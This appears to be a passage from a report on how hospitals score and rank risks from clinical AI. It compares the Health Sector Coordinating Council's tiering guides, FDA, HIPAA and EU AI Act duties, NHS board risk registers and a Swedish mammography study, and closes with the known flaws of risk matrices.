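| Data sensitivity | None | Limited | Identifiable patient data | Patient data at scale, or highly sensitive data |
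| Equity and bias risk | Minimal | Possible | Likely | High impact on a population |

The autonomy levels resemble those for self-driving cars. At Level 1, the AI supports a person who stays in full control. At Level 2, it does complex tasks, but a person must approve the result. At Level 3, it acts within set limits while a person supervises. At Level 4, it acts alone except in unusual cases. Level 5 has no human oversight, and the Council considers this level theoretical in clinical care.

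The five scores add up to a total, and the total gives the tier:

| Total | Tier |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low |
| 5–8 | Medium |
| 9–12 | High |
| 13–15 | Critical |

The guides call for more safeguards for High systems than for Medium ones. Under the April guide, every system needs a plan for downtime, but only High and Critical systems need a fallback that staff have tested. The May guide reserves threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the system) and simulated attacks for the same two tiers. It also advises hospitals with 200 to 500 beds to set up an AI subcommittee, which passes High and Critical decisions up to a more senior group. At the 400-bed example hospital, that group might never review a Medium system.

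### Scores for the three example systems

The example hospital's staff might score its systems like this:

| Dimension | Mammography reader | Sepsis alert | Note-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Influence on clinical decisions | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Equity and bias risk | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8 (Medium)** | **8 (Medium)** | **7 (Medium)** |

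A missed cancer can kill, but a radiologist also looks at every X-ray, so the mammography reader gets 2 for patient safety. It gets 2 for influence because its marks and score can sway the radiologist. It gets 1 for autonomy because the May guide lists radiology AI that flags abnormalities as an example of Level 2. The X-rays identify patients but stay on the hospital's own server, so staff give it 2 for data. It gets 1 for bias because it may work less well for women from groups that were rare in its training data.

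The sepsis alert gets the maximum score for patient safety because sepsis can kill within hours and nobody notices when an alert fails to appear. Its influence score is 2 because it prompts a nurse to check the patient but doesn't choose the treatment. Its autonomy score is 0 because the guide lists clinical alerts under Level 1. It also gets a 2 because it reads identifiable records and a 1 because it might be less accurate for some groups of patients.

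The note-drafting tool gets 1 for patient safety and 1 for influence because a wrong note usually does harm indirectly, when someone later relies on it. The doctor must approve each draft, so the tool is at Level 2 and gets 1 for autonomy. It gets 3 for data because its supplier receives about 60,000 recordings a month. Speech recognition may make more mistakes with some accents, which adds 1 for bias.

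Three very different systems therefore end up in the same tier, though the first two are one point below High. The guide doesn't define "at scale", so an assessor who thought 12,000 mammograms a year met the description would give the mammogram reader 3 for data, which would bring its total to 9 and make it High.

### Rules that override the total

The April guide has two rules that can raise a system's tier. One is a list of triggers that make a system Critical whatever its total:

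- It takes clinical actions without human approval.
- It makes diagnosis or treatment decisions directly.
- Its failure could cause severe harm or death.

The other rule says that if the total and the guide's written descriptions point to different tiers, the hospital should use the higher tier. The sepsis alert's total places it in Medium, but the description of High includes predictive models that influence treatment planning. If the hospital decides that the alert fits this description, it should rate the alert High.

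The third trigger is hard to apply. Taken literally, it would make the sepsis alert and the mammography reader Critical, because a failure of either could contribute to a death. Even the note-drafting tool might qualify, since leaving out a drug allergy can be fatal. But the same guide puts decision support under Medium if a clinician makes the final decision. The Council presumably meant failures that nobody could catch in time, though the trigger doesn't include that condition.

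The May guide's scoring template has neither the triggers nor the rule about the higher tier. A hospital that used this template alone would leave all three systems at Medium. Elsewhere, however, the guide has a separate table that assigns tiers by description rather than by points:

| Tier | Description | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Direct clinical decisions; life-safety; FDA-regulated; large-scale patient data | Annual |
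| High | Influences clinical workflows; significant patient data; operational dependency | "Biannual" |
| Moderate | Administrative automation; limited patient data | Annual |
| Low | General productivity tools; no patient data | None specified |

The table doesn't specify whether a system needs one of the listed features or all of them. If one is enough, all three of the example hospital's systems are Critical: the mammography reader because the FDA regulates it, the sepsis alert because lives depend on it, and the note-drafting tool because of its recordings. The guide's advice on listing a hospital's AI rates sepsis prediction as High, so the same sepsis alert can be Medium, High or Critical, depending on which appendix the hospital uses.

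The Council's reassessment schedule is also inconsistent, because it calls for "biannual" reassessment of High systems. If that means twice a year, as it normally does, hospitals would reassess High systems more often than Critical ones. If the Council meant every two years, hospitals would reassess High systems less often than Moderate ones.

The April guide recommends writing one or two sentences on why a system belongs in its tier. This would probably be more useful than being cautious and always taking the highest tier that either guide supports. If nearly every clinical system is Critical, the tiers no longer help staff decide which to review first.

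### What the total leaves out

None of the five dimensions measures how likely an attack is. If the note-drafting company left its database open to the internet, the tool's total would be 7. Closing the database and encrypting the recordings would make a theft much less likely, but the total would still be 7. The total mainly describes how much harm the system could do, so it is closer to an impact rating than to a risk score.

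Other parts of the May guide do include likelihood, including a short template for assessing safety hazards and a template for threat modelling. In the threat-modelling template, staff rate the likelihood and impact of each threat as low, medium or high, then record a risk score, the protections in place and the residual risk. It lists eight threats, including data poisoning, altered images and both kinds of prompt injection. But it doesn't define the ratings or explain how to combine them, and it leaves out ransomware and ordinary theft from a supplier's database. A hospital would need to add these because they are the two kinds of attack with the best evidence.

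The total also gives little weight to data theft. Data sensitivity can supply at most 3 of the 15 points. Consider an AI tool that suggests which old bills staff should check for mistakes. Its supplier holds the names, diagnoses and Social Security numbers of a million patients. The tool has no effect on treatment, so its total could be:

0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 3, or Low.

In the guide's separate table, large-scale patient data marks a system as Critical, while a Low system has no patient data. The tool could therefore receive ratings at opposite ends of the scale from the same guide.

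The April guide's rule about taking the higher tier might not fix this, because its tier descriptions cover what happens if the AI fails or makes errors. A thief can copy a million records from a tool that is working perfectly. The hospital could rule out Low by arguing that the cost of a breach is a "significant" financial outcome, but someone has to make that argument.

The two guides also word the data dimension differently, as "Sensitivity of data and exposure risk" in April and "Data sensitivity" in May. "Exposure risk" is the nearest thing to likelihood in either guide's total. Under the April wording, a hospital could give 3 to a supplier with weak security and 2 to a well-protected one that holds the same records. Both would get the same score under the May wording. However, the April guide does not define scores of 1 and 2, so two assessors could easily disagree about how much exposure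 should count.

The April guide partly makes up for this with a set of quick questions. One is whether the tool processes or stores patient data externally or involves other companies. A tool that handles patient data, has limited human intervention and carries a moderate to high financial risk is "likely High". The note-drafting tool meets only two of these conditions, because a doctor reviews every draft.

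### The quarterly board report

The May guide recommends that a hospital's board get a report on AI at least every three months, and it supplies a template. The report opens with a summary of three to five sentences and then has six parts:

1. **Systems.** How many AI systems the hospital has, how many are in each tier and at each autonomy level, and how many unapproved tools staff have found.
2. **Weaknesses.** How many flaws are open or overdue, how long repairs take, and how many of the required simulated attacks testers have completed.
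3. **Incidents.** Attacks, exposures of patient data, harm to patients and near misses.
4. **Suppliers.** How many there are, which have overdue security checks, and how many systems depend on the same underlying model.
5. **Oversight.** Scores from 1 to 5 for how well the hospital governs its AI, with any audit findings and new regulations.
6. **Decisions.** What the AI committee has decided and what it needs from the board.

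The overall score in the fifth part is normally the lowest of three scores, not their average, so that good paperwork in one area doesn't hide a serious gap in another. A hospital with scores of 4, 4 and 2 would report a 2.

The fourth part may be the most valuable, because departments that buy AI separately might not realise they depend on the same company. The Council's sample text describes seven clinical systems that all rely on one provider's model.

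The confusion about tiers also affects the first part. The example hospital would report three Medium systems and no others if it used the totals, but three Critical systems if it used the table of descriptions. The board would probably react very differently to the two reports, even though the hospital's AI was the same.

The template has no place for a likelihood, an expected loss or a score out of 25. A board member could learn from it that the hospital has four flaws overdue for fixing, but not whether they matter more than the shortage of intensive care nurses. To make that comparison, the hospital still has to describe the threats as scenarios and score them in its main risk register.

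Filling in the Council's questionnaires and reports takes a lot of work, and some companies sell software to help. Ed Gaudet, who co-led both guides, works for one such company, Censinet, which sells risk assessment tools to hospitals. Another co-lead of the May guide works for Google, which sells AI, and the third, Samantha Jacques, works for a hospital system, McLaren Health. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but Censinet could benefit if hospitals adopt longer assessments. The scoring template also gives no evidence for its cut-offs or for weighting the five dimensions equally.

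### The FDA and exploitability

The FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. The example hospital's mammography reader is clearly a device. Whether its sepsis alert is one depends on the alert's design and intended use. According to the April guide, the FDA does not regulate tools that record consultations.

In February 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on device cybersecurity. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the new version mainly updates references to the agency's quality system rules. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess safety and security separately. In the safety assessment, they can estimate how often a part will fail. In the security assessment, they rate exploitability, or how easily an attacker could use a weakness. The FDA's reason is that nobody can work out the likelihood of a cyber incident from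 historical data or modelling.

A manufacturer might assess the mammography reader like this:

1. List the ways in which someone could attack the reader and everything connected to it. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker already controls the hospital's network and can alter or block messages.
2. Rate how easily the attacker could exploit each weakness. Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case or justify a lower rating.
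3. Add protections and rate the weakness again.
4. Carry any remaining danger to patients over to the safety assessment.

The FDA's approach can give a very different answer from a hospital's risk matrix. The example hospital gave hidden tampering a likelihood of 1, partly because nobody has good evidence of it happening. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer could not dismiss the threat for lack of past cases. If its own tester loaded an altered model, the manufacturer should expect criminals to become more able to do the same over the device's life.

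The FDA's argument is much stronger for tampering than for ransomware. Public counts support a rough rate of 1% to 8% a year for disruptive attacks on a hospital, but they cover whole hospitals, and no similar count exists for a single model of mammography reader. Exploitability is less useful to a board, which can't use it to compare a cyber threat with a risk such as a nurse shortage.

The guidance is not binding, but section 524B of the main American law on medical devices is. Since March 2023, it has required manufacturers to show the FDA how they will maintain the security of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

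In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives. In early 2026 the final version was still on the agency's "B-list" of lower-priority planned publications, but FDA reviewers have already started asking about threats to AI. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, describes a "dramatic increase" in questions on subjects such as data poisoning.

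An AI model can change after the FDA authorises it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can get advance approval for certain kinds of update, then make them without a new application if the device remains safe and effective. In August 2025 the FDA published final guidance on what makers of AI devices should include in a request for this approval. A hospital that rated the reader at purchase may need to rate it again after such an update. The April guide also warns that a regulator's approval doesn't ensure that a product's risk to the hospital is under control.

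### HIPAA and the delayed Security Rule

HIPAA is the main American law on the privacy of health data. Its Security Rule requires hospitals, and suppliers that handle patient data for them, to analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. Both must consider how likely and how serious each risk is. The rule doesn't prescribe a scale, so a hospital can use a risk matrix, FAIR or another method.

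The rule makes no exception for AI, so the example hospital's analysis should include the recordings that leave through the note-drafting tool, the X-rays on the mammography reader's server and the records behind the sepsis alert. A Low or Medium tier under the Council's scheme wouldn't excuse the hospital from including them. But the rule covers AI only where patient data is involved, and a model that someone poisoned before the hospital bought it might harm patients without any breach of their data.

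In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule, including multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), encryption, vulnerability scanning and better lists of equipment, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The department had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) describes the new date as a projection that could change again.

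In December 2025, more than 100 health care organisations asked the health secretary to withdraw the proposal, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports. They objected partly to its cost, which the government estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. According to Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*, the existing rule remains in force during the delay, and the government continues to bring cases under it.

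### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into four risk levels: unacceptable (which it bans), high, limited and minimal. A system's level depends on its purpose and the law's categories, so a hospital can't lower it by installing better protections. For medical devices, the high-risk class covers AI that needs an independent assessment under EU device law, which includes most software that helps with diagnosis. *AI Act Compliance Within the MyHealth@EU Framework* (Simjanoska Misheva, Shahpaski and colleagues, 2025) describes AI for clinical decision support as automatically high-risk, which is slightly too broad.

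The mammography reader would therefore be high-risk in Europe, and the sepsis alert probably would be too. The note-drafting tool might not be if it only writes down what the doctor and patient said.

Article 15 of the Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Where appropriate, suppliers must guard against specific attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article is more specific to AI than the American rules, but it doesn't require a likelihood rating or set a pass mark.

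Suppliers must also keep technical documentation. According to Simjanoska Misheva and colleagues, it includes where the training data came from, how the system performed in tests, and how the supplier assessed its risks. Much of this would help a hospital judge the danger of poisoning. The supplier has to give the file to the authorities on request, but a hospital might see only part of it.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports. It postponed them as follows, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*:

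| Kind of high-risk AI | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone AI, such as systems used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The delay covers Article 15 and the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Europe's laws on medical devices and data protection still apply.

### NIST and OWASP

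NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is a preliminary draft that applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI in any industry. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The profile helps an organisation decide what to work on, but it doesn't produce a score. NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026.

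OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free advice on software security, is developing a severity score for AI agents. According to the security company Spektion, the method starts with a software flaw's CVSS score and adjusts it for ten features of the agent that could make an attack worse. It then adjusts for the threat and the protections in place. The system was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

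OWASP's score would be of little use to the example hospital today because none of its three systems is an agent. It would become more relevant if the note-drafting tool could also order drugs. A flaw that let someone change a draft would then let them change a prescription, and a score that accounted for this should be higher. But like CVSS, it rates the severity of a flaw, not the chance of an attack on a particular hospital.

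### Which duties fall on the hospital?

The law places most duties concerning a product's design on its supplier, and most duties concerning its use on the hospital:

| Source of duty | Supplier | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Show the FDA that an internet-capable device is secure, and maintain that security | No matching duty under section 524B |
| HIPAA | Protect the patient data it handles for the hospital | Analyse the risks to its data, and have a contract with each supplier that handles the data |
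| EU AI Act (for medical devices, from August 2028) | Meet Article 15 and keep technical documentation | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and report problems |
| The Council's guides (voluntary) | Answer security questions and report changes and incidents | Assign a tier, review the system and report to the board |

The division of duties between manufacturer and hospital isn't always clear-cut. The FDA allows a manufacturer to pass some remaining risk to the people who use a device, but only if the manufacturer understands the risk and has explained it to them. For example, the mammography reader's manual might tell the hospital to keep the server on a separate part of its network. If the hospital doesn't, the risk is higher than the manufacturer assessed. A hospital that develops its own AI can also take on some of the supplier's duties.

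The Council argues in its May guide that a hospital can't fully hand over responsibility for AI to a supplier, just as it can't sign away its duties under HIPAA. The guide uses "must" for many of its recommendations, but following it is optional and doesn't guarantee that a hospital complies with the law.

A contract can turn some of the recommendations into binding duties. Suppose the company behind the mammography reader discovers that someone has altered its model. No patient data has leaked, so HIPAA's rules on reporting breaches might not apply. The Council recommends that suppliers report such tampering without unreasonable delay, and within 72 hours where a law or contract requires notice. If the hospital's contract doesn't require notice, radiologists could keep using the altered model while the company investigates.

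## Where do threats to AI rank among a hospital's other risks?

In the NHS risk registers described below, cyberattacks and digital outages score about as high as funding shortages and higher than staffing risks. Threats to clinical AI rarely have their own entry. When a Swedish hospital listed the risks of one AI system in detail, its staff proposed more remedies for missed symptoms, pressure on radiologists and declining accuracy than for cyberattacks.

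### Scores in NHS registers

NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, publish board assurance frameworks, which are short registers of the risks that could stop them from achieving their main aims. Trusts usually score each risk out of 25, so a reader can compare the risk of a cyberattack with that of a budget deficit.

Royal Papworth's *BAF Report* (2026) covers 14 risks at a heart and lung hospital in Cambridge. A digital outage, a failure to balance the budget, and too little capital for buildings and equipment share the top score of 20, while unsafe care scores 12.

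The hospital's staffing plan scores 16 because the hospital was overspending on pay while its staff grew, not because it was short of nurses (Elwood and Matenga, 2026, *Board Assurance Framework Report*). A hospital with too few nurses could have the same score.

Until November 2025, the hospital listed the digital outage entry as a "Cyber" risk. It then widened the entry to cover any digital failure and moved the original cyber risk to a lower register. The hospital scores the outage risk at 20 both before and after counting its protections, which include daily backups, yearly exercises and a computer on each ward that can print vital patient information.

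Other NHS organisations give similar scores for digital risks:

- **St George's, Epsom and St Helier.** This group of London and Surrey hospitals kept its digital risk at 20, partly because of cyber threats, HTN (2026) reported. It also created three "extreme" IT risks: a cyberattack, a data centre failure and a network failure.
- **NHS Blood and Transplant.** The loss of critical computer systems scores 20, mainly because of cybersecurity, according to NHSBT's *Board Assurance Framework* (2026). A separate risk of disruption, driven mainly by failing buildings and infrastructure, scores 16.
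- **NHS England.** The national body that oversees the trusts gave the maximum score of 25 to a cyberattack, a data breach and a shortage of funding, as its strategic risk register shows (NHS England (2025) covers the whole health service, not a single hospital).

Scores for financial risks vary more. ESNEFT (2026), the trust that runs hospitals in Colchester and Ipswich, scored its financial risk 16 and its capital risk 9. Royal Papworth's capital score is higher, partly because it needs to pay for a new health record system.

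| Kind of risk | Scores out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack or digital failure | NHS England 25; Royal Papworth 20; St George's group 20; NHSBT 20 |
| Finance | NHS England 25; Royal Papworth 20; ESNEFT 16 |
| Capital and buildings | NHS England 20; Royal Papworth 20; NHSBT 16; ESNEFT 9 |
| Staffing | NHS England 20; Royal Papworth 16 |
| Harm from AI | No separate entry at NHS England or Royal Papworth |

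An everyday problem with records can score 20, as high as a digital outage that closes much of a hospital. NBT's *Board Assurance Framework*, from a hospital trust in Bristol, gives that score to "hybrid clinical noting", presumably a mixture of paper and electronic notes, because it can delay decisions or make them less accurate.

The scale also cannot show a risk growing once it has the maximum score of 25. *NHS job cuts a risk to cybersecurity*, by the health managers' union MiP, reports that NHS England raised cyber risk to its highest level in June 2026, and that its head, Jim Mackey, said that month that the risk environment had changed "really dramatically". But the register had already scored cyber risk at 25 the previous December.

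### Does AI have its own entry?

NHS England's strategic register has an entry for the risk of using too little new technology, but none for harm from AI. The underuse risk is scored 20 in the summary and 25 in the detailed entry of the same document. The register also lists guidance and staff training on AI among the protections against a data breach.

According to *Risk management* (Marsh and Lester, 2026), NHS England had lowered its data breach score by June 2026, partly because of better AI governance. A separate register of operational risks had gained an entry about AI in medical devices. That entry concerns a possible "innovation freeze" if NHS England can't meet new regulatory requirements, rather than an attack on the devices.

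At Royal Papworth, the risks to a single system come under two different entries in the risk register. The hospital uses a system called M-ighty to alert a specialist team when a patient is getting worse. The register doesn't describe M-ighty as AI, but it does much the same job as the example hospital's sepsis alert. M-ighty's fragility and the delay in replacing it come under unsafe care, which scores 12, while the risk that someone hacks it comes under the digital outage, which scores 20. A board member would have to read both entries to understand the risks to M-ighty.

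Some organisations do name AI as a risk, mainly because of how their own staff might use it. The Welsh Ambulance Services trust treats unauthorised or inappropriate use of tools such as ChatGPT as a separate risk and rates it high, according to HTN's *Welsh Ambulance Services board updates on digital KPIs, IG, and risks* (2025). The trust's concerns include data protection and the rules on medical devices. Black Country Healthcare, by contrast, included unapproved AI tools in its cybersecurity work, according to HTN (2025). Its head of cybersecurity also sits on the committee that oversees AI.

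Published registers probably leave out some details on purpose. DBTH (2025), the hospital trust for Doncaster and Bassetlaw, refused to release information about how it oversees cybersecurity, arguing that disclosure could help attackers. A trust could have a detailed but unpublished entry on attacks against its AI.

### A Swedish hospital's list of AI risks

Capio S:t Göran, the Swedish hospital that replaced a breast screening radiologist with AI, was the first to do so in population-wide screening. To draw up its list of risks, Gerigoorian and colleagues held sessions with ten members of staff:

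- three breast radiologists
- three radiographers, who take the X-rays
- a controller, who deals with finances
- an IT manager
- an operations manager
- the person responsible for another AI project

The IT manager's session lasted 40 minutes and the others lasted 30. Two engineering students ran them, using prompts such as "What could go wrong if AI replaced the radiologist?" In the group sessions, people wrote down their ideas before the discussion so that they wouldn't influence one another. The students made sure every session covered all eight domains of hospital risk.

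The researchers then interviewed two outside experts from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. One was an associate professor who studied how people use computers. The other, a PhD student in cybersecurity and machine learning, was the only security specialist they consulted.

Of the 23 risks that remained from the original 87, all but two could also affect a second domain. For example, a software update that makes the AI less accurate is a technical problem, but it could lead to a missed cancer.

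Next, the lead researcher, the head of breast imaging and the IT manager worked out what to do about each risk. They kept only the actions that they all considered effective and practical, which left 51. These four risks had the most actions:

- Radiographers can't answer patients' difficult questions about the AI.
- The remaining radiologist misses symptoms that a patient has reported.
- That radiologist feels more pressure as the only person who can catch the AI's mistakes.
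- The AI becomes less accurate.

All of these can happen without an attacker. The number of actions doesn't measure danger, though, because a serious risk may have only one good remedy. For cybersecurity, the group mainly recommended assessing the AI's security risks and then introducing suitable protections, which left the detailed assessment for later.

Gerigoorian and colleagues describe the likelihood of the AI project causing a data breach or a shutdown as low, but the potential impact as severe. They argue that the project adds no significant security risk because the AI server is on the hospital's premises. They didn't score the risks numerically or follow a formal standard for risk analysis. If likelihood and impact were each scored out of five, "low" could mean 1 or 2 and "severe" could mean 4 or 5, so multiplying them could give a risk score from 4 to 10.

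The paper is useful for learning what problems staff expect, but it is weak evidence of how likely an attack is. It does not discuss tampering, which a group with so little security expertise could easily have overlooked.

### Rankings by risk managers and safety experts

Gerigoorian and colleagues also cite *Development of an enterprise risk inventory for healthcare* (Etges, Grenon and colleagues, 2018), which found cybersecurity to be the top enterprise risk in health care. Etges, Grenon and colleagues listed 28 risks, using published guidelines and interviews with 15 risk professionals in Brazil and the United States. They then surveyed risk managers, partly at an American conference, and received 53 complete replies.

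Cybersecurity ranked first in the survey, and sentinel events, which are serious failures in patient care, ranked second. But the survey asked only how strongly respondents agreed that each risk was important, so a hospital can't turn the results into likelihood or impact ratings. Respondents could also agree about as many risks as they liked, and more than half agreed that every one of the 28 was important.

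The survey ran from October 2017 to January 2018, a few months after the WannaCry attack disrupted the NHS. The list had no entry for AI.

More recent rankings do include AI, usually separately from cybersecurity. Kodiak Solutions, an American company, publishes a yearly list of risks based on conversations with hospital leaders and risk assessments or audits at hundreds of healthcare organisations. In its 2025 list, AI ranked first among financial and operational risks, while cybersecurity was among the IT risks, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Cybersecurity, Generative AI Among Top Risks for Healthcare Organizations in 2025*. Kodiak advised hospitals to check the quality of their data, how they test and govern AI, and whether staff have enough training. Kodiak's experts carry out audits, so the company could benefit when hospitals follow this advice.

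ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranks health technology hazards each year. Ransomware and other cyber threats topped its 2018 list, ahead of badly cleaned endoscopes, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Cybersecurity, digital failures called top hospital hazards*. Citeline's *Cybersecurity Threats Top ECRI's 2018 Health Tech Hazards List* reports that ECRI considered factors such as how severe and frequent each hazard was and how widely it could spread.

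ECRI's 2026 list of health technology hazards ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first and poor preparation for a sudden loss of digital systems second. The chatbot hazard is mainly that people trust wrong answers, which can happen without an attacker. The list covers only technology, so it doesn't compare either hazard with other hospital risks, such as a shortage of nurses.

### Attacks compared with other AI failures

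An AI system can harm patients without being attacked. Its accuracy can drift, getting worse as patients, equipment or software change. It can also be biased, working less well for some groups than others. UKHSA, the British agency that protects public health, included bias, health inequalities and misinformation among the main risks of AI to the country's health security.

Di Palma and colleagues discuss attacks alongside these other failures and illustrate them with four imagined cases:

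1. An AI that diagnoses pneumonia misses patients because their X-rays are of poor quality.
2. Intruders break into a telemedicine system, and staff have to return to manual work.
3. An AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first underestimates how ill some ethnic groups are.
4. A hospital accidentally shares COVID-19 patients' data with an outside organisation.

Only the second case involves an attacker, yet Di Palma and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity "may receive a high priority score" because of its legal and reputational effects. They don't calculate a score for it or for the other failures. Their reasoning could explain why cybersecurity ranks higher with a hospital's board than with its radiologists. A data breach can bring fines and bad publicity even if no patient is physically hurt, while a small loss of accuracy may harm patients without anyone reporting it.

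Suppose a faulty update to the example hospital's mammography reader does as much damage as the hidden tampering described earlier, causing about 7 missed cancers over a full year. The two risks then differ in how often they happen and how quickly staff notice them.

Suppose also that the supplier updates the reader twice a year, and that 1 update in 50 is this bad. The chance of at least one bad update in a year is:

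1 − 0.98² = about 4%.

If staff check the reader's accuracy and find the problem within a month, the expected harm is:

0.04 × (7 ÷ 12) = about 0.023 missed cancers a year.

For hidden tampering that lasts a year, with a 0.1% chance of happening, it is:

0.001 × 7 = 0.007 missed cancers a year.

On these guesses, the expected harm from the faulty update is about three times that from tampering. But if the chance of tampering were 1%, its expected harm would be 0.07 missed cancers a year, three times that of the update. Both estimates of the chance of tampering are plausible, so a hospital can't be sure which risk deserves more attention.

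### Why the rankings differ

S:t Göran's argument about its on-site server makes sense for data theft from a supplier, because the supplier doesn't need to store the X-rays. It is less convincing for a shutdown, because ransomware in the hospital's network could lock the server. Moving the example hospital's mammography reader to the cloud would probably raise its risk score for data theft and lower its score for damage from an attack on the hospital.

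Where threats to AI rank depends partly on whether they have their own entries in the hospital's risk register. If a single entry covers all cyberattacks, ransomware usually determines the score, and the threats to AI can be overlooked. Separate entries may each score too low to reach the board.

Combining only the AI threats doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that the example hospital estimates a 2% annual chance that thieves steal recordings from its note-drafting supplier, a 2% chance that an attack stops the supplier's service, and a 0.1% chance that someone tampers with the mammography reader. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is:

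1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.999) = about 4%.

A 4% chance scores 3 for likelihood on the Lincolnshire scale described earlier. If the hospital uses the worst possible impact, 5, the combined entry scores 15. This score is misleading because almost all of the 4% comes from theft and downtime, while the impact of 5 comes from tampering.

Who does the scoring matters, because people tend to focus on the risks they deal with. In the survey by Etges and colleagues, chief risk officers agreed that a risk was important 83% of the time on average, compared with 73% for clinical risk managers. At S:t Göran, most of the staff consulted worked in or around breast screening, which may explain why they thought of patients' questions and radiologists' workload. NHS England's scores also reflect personal judgement. Marsh and Lester attribute the recent reductions partly to "risk owners' perceptions" of clearer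 direction and stronger governance.

A risk can also rank differently for a country than for an organisation. NHS England's board asked why cyber risk was on its strategic register when a pandemic wasn't. Marsh and Lester explained that a pandemic is a high risk nationally because it could affect everyone. For NHS England itself, they considered a cyberattack more likely and more harmful, given existing pandemic preparations. NHS England later added pandemic preparedness to its operational register.

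### A ranking for the example hospital

With current protections, the example hospital's register might look like this. The ratings are illustrative:

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Too few intensive care nurses | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Ransomware locks the health record | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| A faulty update makes the mammography reader less accurate | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Staff put patient data into an unapproved AI tool | 5 × 2 | 10 |
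| Thieves steal recordings from the note-drafting supplier | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| A building project finishes late | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Someone secretly tampers with the mammography reader | 1 × 5 | 5 |

The faulty update has a lower impact rating than tampering because staff check the reader after each update and would probably find the fault sooner. The theft of recordings gets a 3 for impact because it would distress patients but rarely injure them. A hospital lawyer thinking about lawsuits might give it a 4. The theft would then score 12, level with ransomware, and pass the threshold of 10 for regular reports to the board.

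## How reliable are these scores?

Risk scores can usually distinguish a very large risk from a very small one, but they are unreliable for ranking risks with similar scores. The arithmetic can put a smaller risk above a larger one, and people who rate the same threat often disagree. Threats to clinical AI are harder to score because attackers adapt, tampering can go unnoticed, and several systems may fail together.

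### How a smaller risk can score higher

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. A matrix sorts probabilities and losses into bands, and everything in a band gets the same rating. As a result, it can rank two risks in the wrong order when they fall near the edges of their bands.

Suppose that a hospital rates a 20–40% chance as 2, a 40–60% chance as 3, and a loss of $1–10 million as 3. It then compares two risks:

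| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 39% | 41% |
| Loss | $9.9 million | $1.1 million |
| Matrix score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Expected loss | 0.39 × $9.9 million = $3.86 million | 0.41 × $1.1 million = $0.45 million |

Risk A has more than eight times the expected loss, but Risk B scores higher. B is only slightly more likely, but that puts it in a higher likelihood band, and A's ninefold larger loss doesn't affect the scores because both losses fall in the same band. Narrower bands would make such errors smaller but wouldn't eliminate them, because nearly equal risks could still fall in different bands.

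Cox concludes that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same score or fall in squares whose possible values overlap.

A matrix can even do worse than random guessing if the common risks tend to be mild and the rare ones severe. Consider a very simple matrix that counts a chance above 50% as high and a loss above $5 million as high. A risk is Low if neither is high and Medium if one is:

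| Chance | Loss | Label | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | $4 million | Low | $1.4 million |
| 15% | $6 million | Medium | $0.9 million |
| 5% | $7 million | Medium | $0.35 million |

Both Medium risks are smaller than the Low one, so a manager who trusted the labels would wrongly rank both above it. Hospital cyber risks often follow this pattern. For example, staff uploads are frequent and usually minor, while tampering is probably rare but could kill someone.

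Cox also worked out which colour schemes avoid the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions: every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small change must not turn green straight into red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as possible. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions, with red in the top right corner, green along the left column and bottom row, and yellow elsewhere.

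In any matrix that meets the conditions, the whole bottom row is green, including the square for rare catastrophes, because the row includes events so unlikely that even a catastrophe can have a tiny expected loss. A hospital may still want to give hidden tampering a stronger colour as a precaution, but the colour then reflects the hospital's caution as well as the expected loss.

Failure mode analysis has a related problem. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that its ratings put failures in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. The example hospital gave ransomware a priority number of 90 and hidden tampering 81. If the team raised tampering's detectability rating from 9 to 10, the two would tie:

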